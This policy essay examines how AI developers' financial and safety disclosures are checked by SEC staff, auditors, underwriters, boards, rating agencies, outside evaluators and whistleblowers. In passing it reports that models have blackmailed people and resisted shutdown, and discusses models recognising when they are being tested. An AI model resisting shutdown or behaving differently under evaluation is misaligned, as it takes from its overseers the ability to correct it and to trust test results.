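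AI developers have less need for secrecy than banks because their customers can't withdraw the company's cash. Losing customers reduces a developer's income over months, which gives managers time to cut spending or raise money. Suppliers and lenders can act faster, but many of them already receive private financial information. American accounting rules also require companies to disclose substantial doubt about their survival, even though the warning may do harm.

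Even for banks, publishing bad news sometimes restores confidence. In 2009, American regulators published stress test results for the 19 largest banking groups, which showed that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion or so in additional capital. Investors could see which groups were short of capital and by how much, and the government had promised to provide capital to any that couldn't raise it privately. An AI developer would have no such promise, so it should arrange credit before its position becomes desperate.

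The best solution is probably to publish some information and keep the rest confidential. A developer could publish its cash, commitments by year and expected runway every quarter, starting while it still has plenty of money so that readers don't take the first figure as a sign of distress. Its supervisor could keep confidential the severe stress tests and the parts of the wind-down plan that reveal where the weights are or which suppliers would be hardest to replace.

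## Who checks the disclosure, and does checking improve it?

AI developers have no equivalent of a bank supervisor, so several groups each check part of what they disclose. SEC staff, auditors, underwriters and rating agencies examine what a developer tells investors about its business. Outside evaluators and the developer's own employees are better placed to notice when a safety claim is wrong.

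### How SEC staff review a prospectus

The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance assigns filings to offices that specialise in particular industries. Anthropic gave the industry code for packaged software on the cover of its prospectus, so the filing probably went to staff who usually review software companies. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), staff may read all of a filing, read only the accounts and management's discussion, or look at a few specific issues.

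Suppose the invented developer that halted its training run files a draft with only the boilerplate warning that it "may delay" its products. SEC staff could send a comment letter asking whether it has already delayed any training and what that cost. The company would reply to each comment in writing, and could either add the halt and its $1.3 billion cost to an amended draft or argue that the halt isn't material. Staff could accept the argument or ask again, and the company could take the dispute to more senior officials. Once it had resolved every comment, it would ask the SEC to declare the registration effective, which would let it sell the shares.

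SEC staff check whether the company has followed the disclosure and accounting rules, not whether its shares are a good investment or its models are safe. They can ask for more information, but they don't normally visit the company to inspect its test records.

The SEC publishes the letters and replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. Before 2012, the minimum was 45 days (SEC, 2011). In an ordinary listing, people therefore buy the shares before they can read what staff asked. The main exception is for a draft so poor that staff refuse to review it until the company fixes it, in which case the SEC publishes its letters shortly after sending them. Companies can ask the SEC to withhold confidential passages.

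### What the SEC asked SpaceX

SpaceX submitted its draft to the SEC on 30 March 2026 and received the first comment letter on 24 April. In *Post-mortem*, McKenna and Usvyatsky (2026) counted 56 comments in that letter. The average first letter in a Deloitte sample of 50 recent listings had 22 comments, and the longest had 45. SpaceX went through four rounds of comments before it listed on 12 June, and the SEC released the letters on 13 July.

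The number of comments isn't strong evidence that staff were especially worried about SpaceX. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, received 55 comments in its first letter, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba received 86. Large companies with several businesses give staff more to ask about. First listings also involve more correspondence than other filings. Deloitte's *1.4 Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review* found that staff closed more than 90% of all reviews between 2019 and 2023 after one or two letters.

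In May, McKenna and Usvyatsky had compared SpaceX's confidential draft with its public prospectus and guessed which changes came from SEC staff. The letters confirmed many of their guesses, including those about the risk factors and the expected life of property and equipment. The second matters for an AI developer because the assumed life of its chips affects its reported profit. McKenna and Usvyatsky don't list AI safety or liquidity among the main subjects, though comments on risk factors could have touched on either.

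SpaceX also won some arguments with SEC staff, who let it keep reporting its AI business as a single segment, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's Review of SpaceX*. Investors therefore don't get separate profit figures for developing Grok and for renting computing capacity to Anthropic. An outsider couldn't have learned of this dispute by comparing the two versions of the prospectus, because the relevant text didn't change.

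Some investors wanted answers sooner. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* quotes a letter that raised the question of testing xAI's assets for a loss in value, and reports that SOC Investment Group was waiting to see the SEC's comments. On 10 June, two days before SpaceX listed, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the listing until the agency had taken steps to protect investors, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

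### Anthropic's drafts, and the letters still to come

Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that the SEC had declared its registration effective that day. Allowing for Thanksgiving, the letters can appear on 17 December 2026 at the earliest, but they may take longer. The SEC made public its letters to Figma, a design software company, eight weeks after Figma listed in 2025. With the same delay, Anthropic's would appear in mid-January 2027.

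Anthropic's drafts of its prospectus are already public. It produced ten versions between 1 June and 17 November. The biggest change for anyone estimating how long its money will last came in the eighth version, when Anthropic first filled in the table of contractual obligations.

Anthropic also corrected its warning about blackmail and resistance to shutdown, acknowledging that models had already done what an earlier draft presented only as a possibility. SEC staff often ask for this kind of correction, but Anthropic's lawyers could have made it without being asked, after reading the court rulings against Alphabet and Facebook.

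The drafts alone can't show who prompted a change. For example, between its draft and its public filing, SpaceX expanded its discussion of the Anthropic contract, but National Law Review couldn't confidently attribute this to the SEC because the business had changed too. Anthropic may have filled in its table because SEC staff insisted, or because it had just finished its third-quarter accounts.

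The letters could settle that question and show whether staff asked about safety. Staff often compare a filing with what executives have said elsewhere, so they may have asked why Anthropic's warnings didn't include Amodei's view that AI could be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. They may also have asked how much it cost to delay training a new model by more than a month.

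### Do comment letters change what companies disclose?

Companies seem to change their filings after SEC staff question them. *SEC Comment Letters and Firm Disclosure* (Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson, 2017) found this by examining companies' disclosures before and after they received comment letters. *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting* (Johnston and Petacchi, 2017) found that about 17% of the reviews it studied led a company to amend its filing immediately. In many other cases, staff accept an explanation or a promise to change the next report.

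It is harder to show that the changes help investors, because staff don't choose companies at random and a company with confusing accounts might have improved them anyway. Johnston and Petacchi found signs that investors were better informed after a review, including a stronger market response to earnings. But a company can satisfy a comment by adding another paragraph of standard warnings.

SEC comment letters can affect companies that never receive one. In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found that companies that had received no letter changed their risk factor disclosures more the following year if SEC staff had commented on those of the industry leader, a close rival or many others in the industry.

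That finding makes Anthropic's letters important for OpenAI. If staff asked Anthropic how often its models recognise tests, OpenAI's lawyers will be able to read the question and Anthropic's reply before OpenAI publishes its own prospectus. One well-chosen comment could therefore improve disclosure at several developers without a new rule. But other developers may conclude that general warnings are enough if staff asked nothing about safety.

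### Auditors, underwriters, boards and rating agencies

| Checker | What it examines | Who pays | What outsiders see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial auditor | Evidence for the figures in the accounts | The company | A short opinion |
| Underwriters | The whole business, including contracts and forecasts | The company, through a discount on the shares they sell | The prospectus, but not the underwriters' own findings |
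| The board's audit committee | The accounts, financial controls and the auditor's work | The company | A brief yearly report |
| Credit-rating agencies | Whether a borrower can repay its debts | Usually the borrower | A rating and the reasons for it |

An auditor tests a sample of the evidence behind the accounts. It might ask banks to confirm Anthropic's cash, read the company's computing contracts and challenge the assumptions used to value its convertible notes. Quarterly figures normally get a lighter review, in which the auditor questions managers and looks for unusual changes but gives no opinion.

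The auditor reads the rest of the prospectus mainly to see whether it contradicts the accounts. If the invented developer wrote that idle computing had cost $600 million but recorded only $300 million in its accounts, the auditor should object. The auditor would have nothing in the accounts to compare with a claim that the developer's model had passed 300 safety tests.

Auditors only partly check a forecast that the cash will last 15 months. They must consider whether there is substantial doubt about the company's survival, but American auditing standards limit that assessment to at most one year past the date of the accounts. For the invented developer, that year ends on 31 December, three months before the money runs out.

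Even these checks often fall short. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024. The board deliberately picks some risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Auditors also don't have to test a newly listed company's financial controls until its second annual report, which Anthropic will file in early 2028. The SEC's proposal for lighter rules could postpone that test.

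Underwriters can ask about anything, including safety. They question managers, read board minutes and get a letter from the auditor confirming that figures in the prospectus match the company's records. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the lead underwriters for Anthropic, could have interviewed its safety staff and hired experts to assess the answers. But underwriters earn their fee only if the sale goes ahead. A hypothetical 1% fee on the first 980 million shares in Anthropic's offering, which sold for about $81.3 billion, would have been about $813 million. Their liability for a misleading prospectus still gives underwriters a reason to investigate.

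Directors can see both the finances and the safety evidence. Anthropic's founders control most of the votes, so it counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need a majority of independent directors, although its audit committee must still be independent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust partly makes up for the lack of that requirement. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, are supposed to have expertise in subjects including AI safety and national security, and choose a majority of the board. They could choose directors able to question both the test results and how long the money will last, but outsiders rarely learn what directors asked.

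Rating agencies can see confidential forecasts, which makes them useful judges of how long a developer's money will last. They care about safety only as far as it affects repayment. An agency might study a six-month halt closely because it would cost the invented developer $5.6 billion, but ignore a flaw that harmed only strangers. Borrowers also choose which agency rates them, which creates a conflict of interest that contributed to the overly generous ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

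### Who checks the safety claims?

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it promised that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports would see complete or nearly complete copies and could criticise its reasoning in public, but it required such reviews only in some circumstances. METR's reviews show that this can work, since METR published its view that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support one of the company's "very low" grades. METR's policy is not to take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Reviewers still depend largely on records that the developer selects.

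Government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are publicly funded and sometimes get access to a model before its release. They publish some results and share others only with the developer or other officials. Developers generally give early access voluntarily, so a tester that embarrassed a company might get less of it next time.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September could see more because they would work inside the company. If managers cut a test from eight weeks to three, an embedded evaluator could notice at the time, while a reviewer reading the finished Risk Report might never find out. OpenAI's Altman promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Readers will have more reason to trust these evaluators if someone other than the developer pays them and they can publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, leaving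 out only details that would help an attacker.

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in the White House accord of 29 September to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could hire a lenient auditor, give it little access and publish nothing without breaking the law.

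Illinois law requires outside audits, with the first due in 2028. Investors and the public will learn more from these audits if the auditors can examine internal models and raw test records as well as the developer's paperwork, and if the published versions include the failures the auditors found.

The version of California's AB 1405 that legislators considered in 2025 would make AI auditors register with the state and would let the public report misconduct. A registry would help people identify bad auditors, but it wouldn't require developers to hire auditors or give them access to anything.

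Who chooses and pays an auditor can greatly affect how accurate the audit is. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

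An AI safety audit requires more judgement than measuring smoke, so it would be harder to repeat and check. But Illinois or a federal agency could collect fees from developers, choose the auditors and have a second team rerun some of the tests.

### What employees can report

Employees may know that a disclosure is false before any outside reviewer does, because they see test results and internal arguments as they happen. California's SB 53 bans developers from retaliating against staff who handle the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. The ban covers reports to the attorney general, federal officials or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly tell directors what staff have reported through it. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary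 of staff reports without names.

SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover everyone who might notice a problem. An accountant who learns that managers cut a safety test short to save money may not be protected, because they may not count as responsible for safety risks. The law also doesn't give employees a general right to take internal documents to journalists.

The SEC's whistleblower programme is open to any employee, including those at private developers, but covers only violations of securities law. A safety researcher would therefore have to explain how the company had misled investors, as well as why its model was dangerous. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects. It protects whistleblowers' identities and usually doesn't publish their tips.

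Companies can use contracts to discourage employees from reporting concerns to regulators. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements illegally restricted contact with regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. SEC rules ban companies from obstructing reports to the agency, and the SEC has enforced these rules against private companies as well as listed ones.

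### Reviewers who see only half the problem

The invented developer planned to restart training after its model passed 300 tests that it didn't appear to recognise. A financial auditor could confirm that the idle computing cost $100 million a week but couldn't judge whether 300 tests were enough. A safety evaluator could judge that but might not know that the developer had only a few months of cash left and needed the model's revenue. Neither could easily tell whether the managers chose 300 tests because the evidence justified that number or because they couldn't afford 600.

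Oil companies often solve part of the first problem by hiring independent petroleum engineers to check their estimates of underground reserves, which accountants aren't qualified to judge. A company that tells investors about such a check generally has to file the engineers' report with the SEC. If a prospectus names the engineers as experts, they must consent and can be liable for their part of it.

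An AI developer could hire safety evaluators in the same way to check its estimate of how often a safeguard fails. But few non-profit evaluators could risk a share of billions of dollars in damages. The SEC already exempts auditors from this kind of liability when a prospectus includes their reviews of quarterly figures, and it could consider a similar exemption for safety reviews. In return, it could require the evaluators to state how many tests they ran themselves and who paid them.

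Safety evaluators would also need some financial information, such as the developer's cash, its payments due over the next year and the cost of each week of delay. They wouldn't have to publish this information or have accounting expertise. With it and the original testing plan, they could ask why managers had shortened a test and whether the managers would still have done so with another year of cash.
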